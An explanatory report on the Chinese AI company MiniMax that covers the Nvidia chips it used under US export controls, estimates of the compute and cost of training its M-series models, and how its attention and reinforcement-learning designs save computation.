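# MiniMax's computing power and training hardware under US chip export controls

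## MiniMax, Nvidia's chips for China and the US export rules

MiniMax is an artificial intelligence company based in Shanghai. Yan Junjie, its chairman and chief executive, founded it around the end of 2021. It makes the M series of large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants), the Hailuo video models, and consumer apps such as Talkie, where people chat with AI characters. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 9 January 2026. According to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it had revenue of $79 million in 2025, 73% of it from outside mainland China, and spent $252.8 million on research and development. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of $116.6 million for the half-year, research spending of $296.9 million and a staff of 568. Both documents attribute the growth in research spending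 mainly to cloud services (rented computers) for training.

The best-documented of those computers contain Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market. MiniMax reported using 512 of them for one stage of training M1, the language model it launched in June 2025. The United States had barred sales of the H800 to China about 20 months earlier. This is much less damning than it sounds, given which chips the rules allowed and when.

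### What the chips do

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor that does many calculations at once. GPUs suit language models because nearly all the models' work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which splits easily into parallel pieces. A GPU's usefulness depends on its computing speed, how much memory it has, how fast it can read that memory, and the bandwidth of its links to other GPUs. How much each matters depends on the job.

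Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of making a model. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and its weights, the numbers that make up the model, are adjusted after each batch. Because the whole text is available from the start, a GPU can process thousands of tokens together and use each weight it reads from memory in many multiplications. Arithmetic speed is therefore usually the bottleneck. But a large model is spread over hundreds or thousands of GPUs, which have to exchange partial results and corrections at every step. If the links between them are slow, the GPUs sit idle.

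Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, has a different bottleneck, memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can read data from its memory. The model writes tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it. For every token, the chip has to read all the weights in use, and it does very little arithmetic with each. If those weights fill 40 gigabytes and the chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second, it can write at most about 84 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them, but memory bandwidth remains a large part of what they are paying for.

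Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training and combines inference with training. The model first writes many answers to a problem, which is inference, and a program or another model scores them. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the answers run to many thousands of tokens, inference can take up much of the time, so a chip with modest arithmetic speed and good memory is at less of a disadvantage than it would be in pre-training.

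Nvidia's chips for China differ from the H100, its leading data-centre GPU of 2022 and 2023, in just these properties. The table gives the commonly published figures for the versions built into servers, with speed in trillions of 16-bit operations a second.

| Chip | Speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
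| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

The designs of Nvidia's H800 and H20 make sense only as responses to particular export rules. The H800 is an H100 with the bandwidth of its links to other chips cut by more than half. The H20 keeps the H100's full link bandwidth and has larger, faster memory, but it has only about 15% of the H100's computing speed, so matching one H800 takes almost seven H20s. This makes the H20 a poor chip for pre-training, though it can perform comparably to an H100 when generating text for users.

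### The rules in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first of these regulations on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to send China any chip that had both a performance score of 4,800 or more and a rate of 600 gigabytes a second or more for moving data on and off the chip. The performance score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 exceeded both thresholds, since it performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of about 15,800, and its links alone run at 900 gigabytes a second.

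The export rules had a loophole that allowed chips of any speed, provided their connections stayed under 600 gigabytes a second. In March 2023 Nvidia released the H800, which had the H100's full speed but links of 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia designed the chip to meet the published limit and sold it openly, and Chinese companies bought it for about seven months.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap in October 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the data transfer test from the previous year's controls, so a score above the limit was now enough for a data-centre chip to be controlled. The H800 has the same score as the H100, more than three times the limit. A second measure, the score divided by the chip's area, covered smaller processors with high performance for their size. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions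 on Advanced Chips* (2023), by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives 17 November as the date the chip rule took effect. On 23 October, however, the government told Nvidia to apply the requirement immediately to the H800 and its other affected data-centre chips.

Under the same package, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. This applies to MiniMax because the annual report gives Shanghai as its headquarters, even though its parent company has its registered office in the Cayman Islands.

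Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, which it sold in China from 2024. Its score is 148 times 16, or 2,368, just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of them. The government's stated reason was the risk that such chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. However, earlier rules had mainly restricted chips by their processing power, where the H20 is weak, while this one restricted them by the bandwidth that makes the H20 good at inference. Inference had become more valuable as models began to write long chains of reasoning before they answered.

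The US soon loosened the restriction, but Nvidia gained little from the change. In July 2025 the company said that Washington would grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Meanwhile, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the chip.

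The H200, an H100 with much more memory, was a bigger opening. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China, with 25% of the sales going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, put the change into the regulations. BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them, provided the chip's performance score is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. But the conditions are strict. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. The exporter must show that the sales take no manufacturing capacity away from American buyers, and the Chinese recipient must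 screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

In 2023 BIS barred the H800 because it matched the H100's speed, even though its links were slower. BIS is now prepared to license a chip with the same speed, links more than twice as fast as the H800's and nearly double the memory. The difference is that Nvidia has since brought out two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, which Washington still bars from China. A Blackwell B200 scores around 36,000, far above the new ceiling.

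It is unclear how many H200s have reached China. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that the American conditions had complicated approvals, and that Beijing was reportedly hesitant to buy as China's own chip industry gathered pace. A single news report is thin evidence of Beijing's policy, especially when it is hedged with "reportedly", but the hesitancy fits what happened with the H20 a year earlier. Chinese developers might want the chips more than their government does, because training on Chinese chips "usually takes more time and more engineering", as Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, said in the same article.

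Two things have limited the supply of Nvidia chips to companies like MiniMax, and only one of them is American. At least from the summer of 2025, a Chinese developer's shortage of hardware may therefore not be due to US export controls alone.

### What MiniMax could lawfully use

Export rules apply when someone ships a chip to China, sends it on from a third country, or transfers it from one holder to another inside China. A company that took delivery of H800s in the summer of 2023 did so lawfully, and the October rule did not make it illegal to keep them. The company could still run them in 2025 or rent out time on them. But the rule would have covered a sale to another Chinese company, because that is a transfer within China.

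M1's hardware therefore does not by itself show whether the export rules were broken. That depends on when the chips were delivered and who received them, neither of which can be inferred from the model name "H800". If the chips were in China and arrived there legally without a special licence, they arrived between March and October 2023 and were at least a year and a half old when MiniMax launched M1. Data centres commonly run GPUs for longer than that, so legal delivery is possible without any unusual assumptions.

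In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) came close to addressing continued use directly, though for a different situation. It restated the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, wherever they are, and added that the guidance did not oblige bona fide data-centre operators to stop using or servicing advanced chips "until further notice". This is not a ruling on H800s from 2023, but it suggests that the agency treats exporting a chip separately from running one already installed. Renting chips abroad raises separate questions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that now covers much of that trade.

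In December 2025, ahead of its share sale, MiniMax told investors that, on the advice of its sanctions lawyers, the group had not been subject to sanctions, and that it had complied with US export control and sanctions law "in all material aspects". It also said that it had developed its products without directly using any material US software or technology. This is surprising, because MiniMax trained M1 on Nvidia chips. The claim presumably depends on the word "directly", since a company that rents its computers can say that its suppliers are the ones buying American hardware. MiniMax acknowledged this indirect dependence in the same disclosure, warning that export controls could prevent its technology vendors in China from obtaining hardware they need to serve it.

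MiniMax made these statements about itself under a stock exchange's disclosure rules, and they only run to December 2025. The Commerce Department could since have added MiniMax to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with controlled US goods without a licence. News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no report that it has. News coverage is weaker evidence than the list itself, but the press would probably have reported the listing of a well-known public company.

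The US Commerce Department's latest additions to its export blacklist were suppliers. In late November 2026 it listed seven firms in Southeast Asia over suspected diversion of AI chips to China. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) identifies them as a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba and six companies tied to Megaspeed. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) places Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore, at the centre of what it calls the Nvidia scandal. MiniMax is not among the seven firms.

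In June, a panel of US agencies approved adding more than a hundred Chinese companies to a blacklist, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. It is not clear whether MiniMax is one of the companies. The only clearance MiniMax is known to have received in 2026 came from China. In October, Chinese state media said that MiniMax and DeepSeek had satisfied China's own controls on taking AI models abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

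## The hardware and cost of training M1 and other MiniMax models

When MiniMax released M1 in June 2025, its technical paper, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), reported that "full RL training" took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, at a rental cost of $534,700. The launch announcement (MiniMax, 2025) gave the same cost for the "entire reinforcement learning phase" and added that it was an order of magnitude less than the company had expected. That suggests an original budget of something like $5 million.

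The claim covers only reinforcement learning, the last stage of M1's training. MiniMax trained the model on roughly 160,000 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and general subjects. It first limited answers to 40,000 tokens, then raised the limit in steps to 80,000. The figure apparently covers both versions that MiniMax released, since the 40,000-token model is an intermediate stage of the 80,000-token one.

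Running 512 GPUs for three weeks (504 hours) uses 258,048 GPU-hours. Dividing $534,700 by that gives an ordinary price of about $2.07 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour for the H800 when it published the cost of its V3 model in December 2024, and specialist American cloud companies were renting out the H100 for roughly $2 to $3 an hour in mid-2025.

MiniMax may never have been billed this amount. Elsewhere in the paper, it describes the three weeks as "equivalent to" a rental cost of about $0.53 million, which suggests a conversion at a standard rate. The difference hardly matters, because even at $3 an hour the total would be only $774,000. The sum is plausible, but it is misleading to treat it as the cost of M1.

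### What the figure leaves out

MiniMax built M1 from MiniMax-Text-01, a language model it had released in January 2025. It continued pre-training that model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them from science, code, books and reasoning material. It then fine-tuned the model on worked examples before beginning the reinforcement learning.

MiniMax gave no cost for the continued pre-training, but a common rule of thumb allows an estimate:

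operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for any one token. M1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only a small share of its weights for each token, 45.9 billion out of 456 billion. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active weight for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are for making a prediction, and about four are for working out how to correct the model.

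By the rule, training M1 on 7.5 trillion tokens takes about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If an H800 averages 40% of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, training takes about 1.45 million GPU-hours. At $2.07 an hour, that costs about $3 million, more than five times the headline figure.

The 40% figure is the least certain number here. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 imply about 35% on the same chip, so 40% is probably a little high for MiniMax. But the conclusion does not depend on it. If every H800 had run continuously at its full 16-bit speed, which no real training run achieves, the continued pre-training would still have taken 580,000 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as the reinforcement learning.

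The original pre-training of Text-01 is an additional cost. Training a model of this size takes about 193,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which costs $400,000 at the same rate. Developers of large models in late 2024 commonly used ten trillion tokens or more. If MiniMax used ten trillion, pre-training Text-01 cost about $4 million, and the three main stages behind M1 cost roughly $7.5 million in total. The published figure would then be about 7% of that total.

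*MiniMax-01* (2025), the paper on Text-01, describes three comparisons that the company made with smaller models before choosing a design. One compared MiniMax's lightning attention (a way for a model to relate each token to earlier ones with less computation) with the standard method, using two models trained on a trillion tokens each. The others compared a mixture-of-experts model with a conventional one, and two ways of keeping the numbers inside the network in range. Together, the six test models would have needed about 119,000 H800-hours, or $250,000, which is nearly half of M1's headline cost.

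At one point during reinforcement learning, M1's scores would not improve until the team traced the problem to a small numerical mismatch between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model on them. Later, as MiniMax raised the limit on answer length, the ends of long answers became garbled. The paper does not give the GPU time spent finding and fixing such problems. Its phrase "a full RL run" suggests that the $534,700 covers one successful run. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of preparing the data, and it is unclear whether it includes the computers that ran the models MiniMax used to grade answers.

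The $534,700 figure for M1 covers only part of its training, so press comparisons with the full cost of training GPT-4 were misleading. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. That is almost 200 times M1's $534,700, but only about 13 times the $7.5 million estimate for M1's three main stages. Part of the remaining gap exists because OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, on an older generation of chips and with older methods.

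DeepSeek's V3 is a better comparison. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, counting only GPU rental, as MiniMax did. M1's two rounds of pre-training cost an estimated $7 million or so. On this evidence, MiniMax was about as economical as DeepSeek, and there is no reason to think it could build a comparable model for a tenth of the price.

According to the prospectus for its share sale, MiniMax spent about $142 million on cloud services for training in the first nine months of 2025, or 266.5% of its revenue. The reinforcement learning of M1 accounts for less than 0.4% of that. The total covers fine-tuning and experiments as well as the main training runs, and MiniMax also makes video and speech models. Still, the total is a better guide to what it costs to compete as MiniMax does than the cost of M1's reinforcement learning.

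### What is known about the other models

MiniMax has described its training hardware most fully for Text-01. *MiniMax-01* reports a "dynamically changing GPU cluster" of 1,500 to 2,500 H800s. The 512 H800s that MiniMax used for M1's reinforcement learning would have been between a fifth and a third of that cluster. MiniMax did not name the hardware for M1's continued pre-training, but the same cluster could have completed it in about 24 to 40 days, well within the five months between Text-01 and M1.

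The paper also mentions the H20, but only for inference. MiniMax tuned its inference software for both the H20 and the H800, and reported using over 75% of the H20's arithmetic speed. That percentage is high, but the H20 is much slower than the H800, which makes it easier to use fully. MiniMax also kept the model under 500 billion parameters so that it would fit on a single machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. The company appears to have trained on H800s and run its models on both chips, as the chips' specifications would suggest.

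MiniMax has disclosed much less about M3, which it released in June 2026. On the model's download page, MiniMax cites *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, by Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), as the technical report. The paper is about M3's attention mechanism, and its main text does not name the hardware used to train M3 or the smaller models on which the team tested the mechanism. The H800 appears only in tests of how fast the software runs. Such tests need very few GPUs, so they show little more than that MiniMax's researchers could still use H800s in 2026.

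There are also signs of contact between MiniMax and Nvidia. One of the paper's 17 authors is an Nvidia employee, and Nvidia has promoted M3's performance on its Blackwell chips, which the US government bars from China. This promotion doesn't mean MiniMax trained M3 on Blackwell, since anyone can download M3 and run it on their own hardware, and Nvidia has an interest in showing that popular models run well on its latest products.

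M3's published size allows an estimate of the computation needed to train it. The model has 428 billion parameters, about 22 billion of them active, according to Nvidia's model card (2026). The number of training tokens is less certain. Nvidia reports that M3 trained on about 100 trillion. MiniMax wrote only that after rebuilding its data pipeline it was "able to scale the training data to the order of 100 trillion tokens". This describes a capacity, and "the order of 100 trillion" could mean 60 trillion or 150 trillion.

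If the number is 100 trillion, the rule gives 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of peak speed, this would take 9.3 million H800-hours, or about 190 days on 2,000 H800s, and cost about $19 million at M1's rate. The table lists this estimate with those for the earlier models. Its only figures from MiniMax are the GPU-hours and cost of M1's reinforcement learning. The rest are estimates that assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, except the operation count for the reinforcement learning, which is the most that 512 H800s could have performed in three weeks.

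| Stage | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2.07 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-01, pre-training | 45.9 billion | 10 trillion (assumed) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 million | $4.0 million |
| M1, continued pre-training | 45.9 billion | 7.5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.45 million | $3.0 million |
| M1, reinforcement learning | 45.9 billion | not given | at most 0.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.26 million | $0.53 million |
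| M3, pre-training | 22 billion | 100 trillion (Nvidia's figure) | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 million | $19 million |

Lower-precision arithmetic would shorten the M3 run without changing the number of operations. An H800 can perform 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit speed, so in the best case the run would take 95 days instead of 190. Real runs gain less because developers keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

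The rule of thumb also leaves out the computation that attention uses to compare tokens with one another. The formulas in Lai and colleagues' paper imply that this adds a little over a fifth to the total for their test model, which has 6 billion active parameters. The share is probably smaller for M3, whose weights require much more computation, but the estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁵ is still more likely to be slightly low than slightly high for a given number of tokens.

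MiniMax could have spent six months training M3 on 2,000 H800s, but that would have been slow for a company that released M1 and M3 only a year apart. It more likely had more GPUs than in 2024, had faster ones, or did much of the work in 8-bit precision. The estimate cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but it does show that a company renting a few thousand H800s could have trained M3. The model's existence is therefore not in itself evidence that MiniMax had access to chips barred from China.

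### What the US investment rule reveals

Further evidence comes from a US Treasury rule that has restricted American investment in Chinese companies developing certain kinds of AI since 2 January 2025. The rule prohibits some investments and makes others "notifiable", meaning the investor may go ahead but must report the deal. Which category applies depends partly on how much computing power the company used to train its models.

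An investment is prohibited if the company develops an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, a summary of the rule by the law firm Pillsbury. The limit is 10²⁴ for systems trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Systems meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use can also trigger the ban, whatever their size. The duty to notify begins at 10²³ operations. M1's continued pre-training alone would have exceeded that level about twentyfold.

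In December 2025 MiniMax told prospective investors that American purchases of its shares were likely to be notifiable rather than prohibited. It based this on its systems' training compute and intended uses. If MiniMax was right, none of its models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by then.

MiniMax had a motive to reach this answer, because a prohibition could have cost it American investment. But it gave the answer in a share-sale document, where a false statement carries legal risk. Some investors had also told the company that they intended to notify the Treasury, so they had presumably reached the same conclusion.

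The estimates for MiniMax's language models agree with the company's statement. Even if the reinforcement learning had run at the full speed of the chips, M1 and its base model, Text-01, would together have used less than 6 × 10²⁴ operations. MiniMax would have had to pre-train Text-01 on more than 25 trillion tokens to take M1 over the limit. Its newest language model at the time, M2, is even further below the limit. The M2 series has only 9.8 billion active parameters, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*, so it would have needed 170 trillion tokens to reach the limit. How much computing went into the video model Hailuo-02 is unclear, so the company's statement is more useful there, since it applied to all the AI systems that MiniMax develops.

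The bound is surprisingly low for a company with MiniMax's budget. At M1's hourly rate and 40% of peak speed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14.5 million, roughly a tenth of what MiniMax spent on cloud services for training in the first nine months of 2025, so it could have afforded a model well over the limit. The most likely explanation is that it spread its computing over several kinds of model and many experiments. It may also have paid more per hour than M1's rate or used its GPUs less efficiently.

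M3 probably passes the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. With 22 billion active parameters, a model reaches it at about 76 trillion training tokens. If Nvidia's figure of 100 trillion is right, M3 is about 30% over the limit before counting attention or any reinforcement learning. If MiniMax meant 60 trillion by "the order of 100 trillion", M3 could still be under. MiniMax warned investors in December 2025 that changes in its technology could trigger the prohibition.

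Crossing the rule's threshold would have limited consequences for MiniMax's existing shareholders. The Treasury Department explains in the rule's text that investors need not sell a stake that was permitted when they bought it merely because the company's activities later changed in ways they did not know about. The rule also exempts many purchases of publicly traded shares, which now include MiniMax's. It would be more likely to cover a private deal, such as a joint venture with an American company.

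The threshold may change. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that Congress wrote the investment restrictions into law in December 2025 through the COINS Act, which had no immediate effect. The Treasury has until March 2027 to issue the regulations the law requires, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

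## Model designs that save computation, and whether export controls explain them

MiniMax redesigned the core of its language models three times between January 2025 and December 2026. A common and plausible explanation for designs like these is that export controls forced them, because a company that can't get enough chips has to do more with each one. This explanation fits some of MiniMax's choices much better than others.

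| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | June 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | Lightning in seven of every eight layers, full in the eighth |
| M2 | October 2025 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | Full |
| M3 | June 2026 | 428 billion | about 22 billion | Sparse |
| M4 | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | Sparse, with a smaller KV cache |

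### Lightning attention

Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the result. If Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, full attention is

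softmax(QKᵀ)V

QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of pairs.

The softmax dictates the order of the work, because it needs the scores before the model can combine any values. Linear attention drops it. What remains is a product of three tables, and (QKᵀ)V equals Q(KᵀV), so the model can multiply K and V first. KᵀV is a small table whose size doesn't depend on the number of tokens. The model can build it up one token at a time:

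Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

oₜ = qₜᵀSₜ

Here S is the running state, o is the output, and q, k and v are the query, key and value of token t. The state stays the same size however long the text gets. But it blends the earlier tokens together, so the model can't look up one of them exactly, as it could with full attention.

Linear attention dates from 2016, but in this form it is slow on a GPU because each update has to wait for the one before. *MiniMax-01* suggests this is probably why no leading open model had adopted it. Lightning attention, developed earlier by members of MiniMax's team, solves the problem by cutting the text into blocks. Within a block, the GPU uses the original order, (QKᵀ)V, and each token ignores later ones. For everything before the block, the GPU multiplies the block's queries by the running state. It then adds the two results and updates the state once for the whole block.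 The work now consists of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly, on blocks small enough to fit in the chip's fastest memory.

Each layer of M1 has 64 attention heads working in parallel, and each head uses lists of 128 numbers. For a text of 100,000 tokens, full attention in one head needs 100,000 × 100,000 × 128 multiplications to compute the scores and as many again to apply them to the values. Half of these are unnecessary because tokens don't attend to later tokens, which leaves about 1.3 trillion. Linear attention needs 2 × 100,000 × 128², or 3.3 billion. Processing the text in blocks of, say, 256 tokens raises this to about 10 billion, still 130 times fewer than full attention.

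M1's design also saves a lot of memory. A model with full attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in its KV cache. If all 80 of M1's layers used full attention, the cache for 100,000 tokens would take up about 33 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Only ten layers do, so the cache takes up a little over 4 gigabytes.

M1 as a whole saves much less than a factor of 130, because it still has those ten layers and must apply its 45.9 billion active parameters to every token. *MiniMax-M1* estimates that M1 needs about 25% of the computation of DeepSeek's R1 for an answer of 100,000 tokens, and under 50% for 64,000. These are theoretical operation counts, and the two models differ in more than their attention. A version of M1 with full attention throughout would need about 2.8 times M1's operations for the last token of a 100,000-token answer, and about twice as many over the whole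 answer. So lightning attention probably accounts for much of the advantage over R1, but not all of it. The saving was particularly useful in M1's reinforcement learning, where the model wrote answers of up to 80,000 tokens.

### CISPO

MiniMax's other main saving in M1 came from learning more from each batch of answers. Writing the answers is expensive, so the training software updates the model several times on the same batch, 16 times in MiniMax's setup. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. The software corrects for this with an importance weight for each token:

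r = π / π′

where π is the probability that the current model gives the token and π′ is the probability it had when the model wrote it.

PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning methods, keep training stable by "clipping". Once the weight of a token in a good answer (its new probability divided by its old one) rises above a limit, the token stops contributing to the updates. MiniMax found that clipping excluded words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark where a model rechecks its reasoning. These words are rare, so their weights can rise quickly. For example, a word whose probability goes from 1% to 3% has a weight of 3.

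CISPO, short for clipped importance-sampling policy optimization, limits the weight and keeps the token. It maximises

J = E[ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ sg(r̂ᵢₜ) Aᵢₜ log π(oᵢₜ) ], with r̂ᵢₜ = min(rᵢₜ, 1 + ε)

E is the average over problems, oᵢₜ is token t of answer i, and N is the total number of tokens in all the answers to a problem. A is the advantage, which is how far an answer's score is above or below the average for that problem, in standard deviations. sg means the software treats the limited weight as a constant when it works out how to change the model. ε sets the upper limit on the weight. The general formula also has a lower limit, which MiniMax in effect switched off.

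If the limit were 1.2, the word in the example would have a weight of 1.2 in the next update, whereas PPO would ignore it. Limiting the weights makes the updates slightly biased, which MiniMax accepted to keep every token.

MiniMax tested CISPO by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems and evaluating it on the AIME 2024 competition. CISPO matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper limit, in half as many training steps, which is the "2x speedup" in the M1 paper. The result comes from one model and one benchmark, and the speedup is measured in training steps rather than GPU-hours. But Qwen2.5-32B uses full attention, so the gain doesn't depend on MiniMax's unusual architecture. MiniMax was still using CISPO for M4 in December 2026, long after it had given up lightning attention.

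### Back to full attention, then to sparse attention

M2 came out four months after M1, with full attention in every layer. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pre-training, explained this choice. On the benchmarks MiniMax used while developing Text-01, the mixture of lightning and full attention had looked as good as full attention alone. At a larger scale, the mixture was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine several pieces of information. MiniMax devised tests for this weakness and improved the design until it seemed to match full attention, but the company couldn't be sure the tests would predict the performance of still larger models.

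Linear attention also had practical problems. Its software was immature, and the running state lost accuracy when stored at low precision. Reusing computation from earlier parts of a conversation, which is routine with full attention, was difficult.

MiniMax tried sliding-window attention, which takes less computation than full attention because some layers use only the most recent tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the two versions scored about the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (85.6 with sliding-window attention and 85.5 with full attention). But on one test of finding information in 128,000 tokens of text, the sliding-window version scored 72, against 90 for full attention. After fine-tuning, it also did worse on several long tasks, including the coding test SWE-bench Verified (50.2 against 54.7), although it did better on some others. These losses mattered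 because MiniMax was designing M2 for long tasks of this kind.

M2 saved computation differently, by using 9.8 billion active parameters instead of M1's 45.9 billion. MiniMax pre-trained it on 29.2 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used for M1, that takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.2 million H800-hours at 40% of peak speed. M1's continued pre-training alone took an estimated 1.45 million H800-hours, for about a quarter as many tokens. If M2's attention heads are the same size as M1's, M2 needs fewer operations per token than M1 up to about 60,000 tokens of text, and more beyond that.

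With M3, MiniMax returned to a form of attention that saves computation, this time sparse attention, which keeps the softmax but applies it to only a small part of the text. According to Lai and colleagues, M3's version first uses a little computation to estimate how relevant each block of 128 tokens is. It then selects 16 blocks, always including the current one, and applies ordinary attention to the roughly 2,048 tokens they contain. The first step still needs more computation as the text grows, but it is so light that the total grows much more slowly than with full attention. Unlike lightning attention, the method can reuse much of the software written for full attention, which addresses one of the main complaints of Sun, a co-author of Lai's paper.

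MiniMax reported that with a million tokens of context, M3 needs one-twentieth of M2's computation per token, reads prompts more than 9 times as fast and writes more than 15 times as fast. But M2 was limited to 192,000 tokens, so the comparison is hypothetical. In short conversations, M3 needs more computation per token than M2 because it has more than twice as many active parameters.

A test by Lai and colleagues is more informative because it compared sparse and full attention in the same 109-billion-parameter design. At a million tokens, sparse attention reduced attention computation by a factor of 28.4. On H800s, the model processed prompts 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast, with similar benchmark scores. The speedups were smaller than the reduction in computation, as one would expect, because a GPU also takes time to move data.

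### Fitting models to the available chips

MiniMax also adapted its models and software to particular chips. Its inference software reached 75% of the H20's peak arithmetic speed, or about 111 trillion operations a second, which an H800 would reach at 11% of its peak. A high percentage is easier to reach on the H20 because it can do only 37 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, compared with 295 for the H800. Still, the result shows that MiniMax could use most of the weaker chip's available speed.

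M4 goes further in this direction. MiniMax wrote that the capacity of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, had been a primary constraint on its research, and that supplies in China were relatively limited. M4 therefore stores most of its KV cache on solid-state drives (SSDs), which are far slower but much cheaper and more plentiful. Only the index and the most frequently used blocks stay in the fast memory.

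This would be impractical with full attention, which reads the whole cache for every token. *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, the Chinese technology site 雷峰网's account of M4's technical report, explains that M4 selects only 128 blocks of 16 tokens each, again 2,048 in total, or 0.2% of a million-token text. M4 also chooses the blocks two layers ahead, so the drives can deliver them while the chip does other work. Its KV cache takes up a quarter as much space per token as the previous version's.

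M4 generates 1,589 tokens per second per chip on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, a Chinese AI chip, according to MiniMax figures that Downing reported in *Huawei’s Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4* (2026). At the test's speed of 100 tokens per second for each user, one chip would serve about 16 people at once. MiniMax's announcement put this at three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1, another large Chinese model, on Nvidia's much more powerful GB300. Because both the model and the chip differ, we can learn a lot about M4's design from this comparison but little about how the two chips compare. That would require running the same model on both.

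These are inference results, and they don't show that MiniMax trained M4 on Huawei chips. The company said it used several kinds of chip in most stages of M4's development, including pre-training, but it didn't say which chips it used for what. Training and inference are also less distinct than they used to be. MiniMax said reinforcement learning and evaluation made up 30–40% of its research computing, and much of that work consists of generating text. A chip that is good only at inference could therefore handle a sizeable part of a model's development, leaving Nvidia GPUs free for pre-training.

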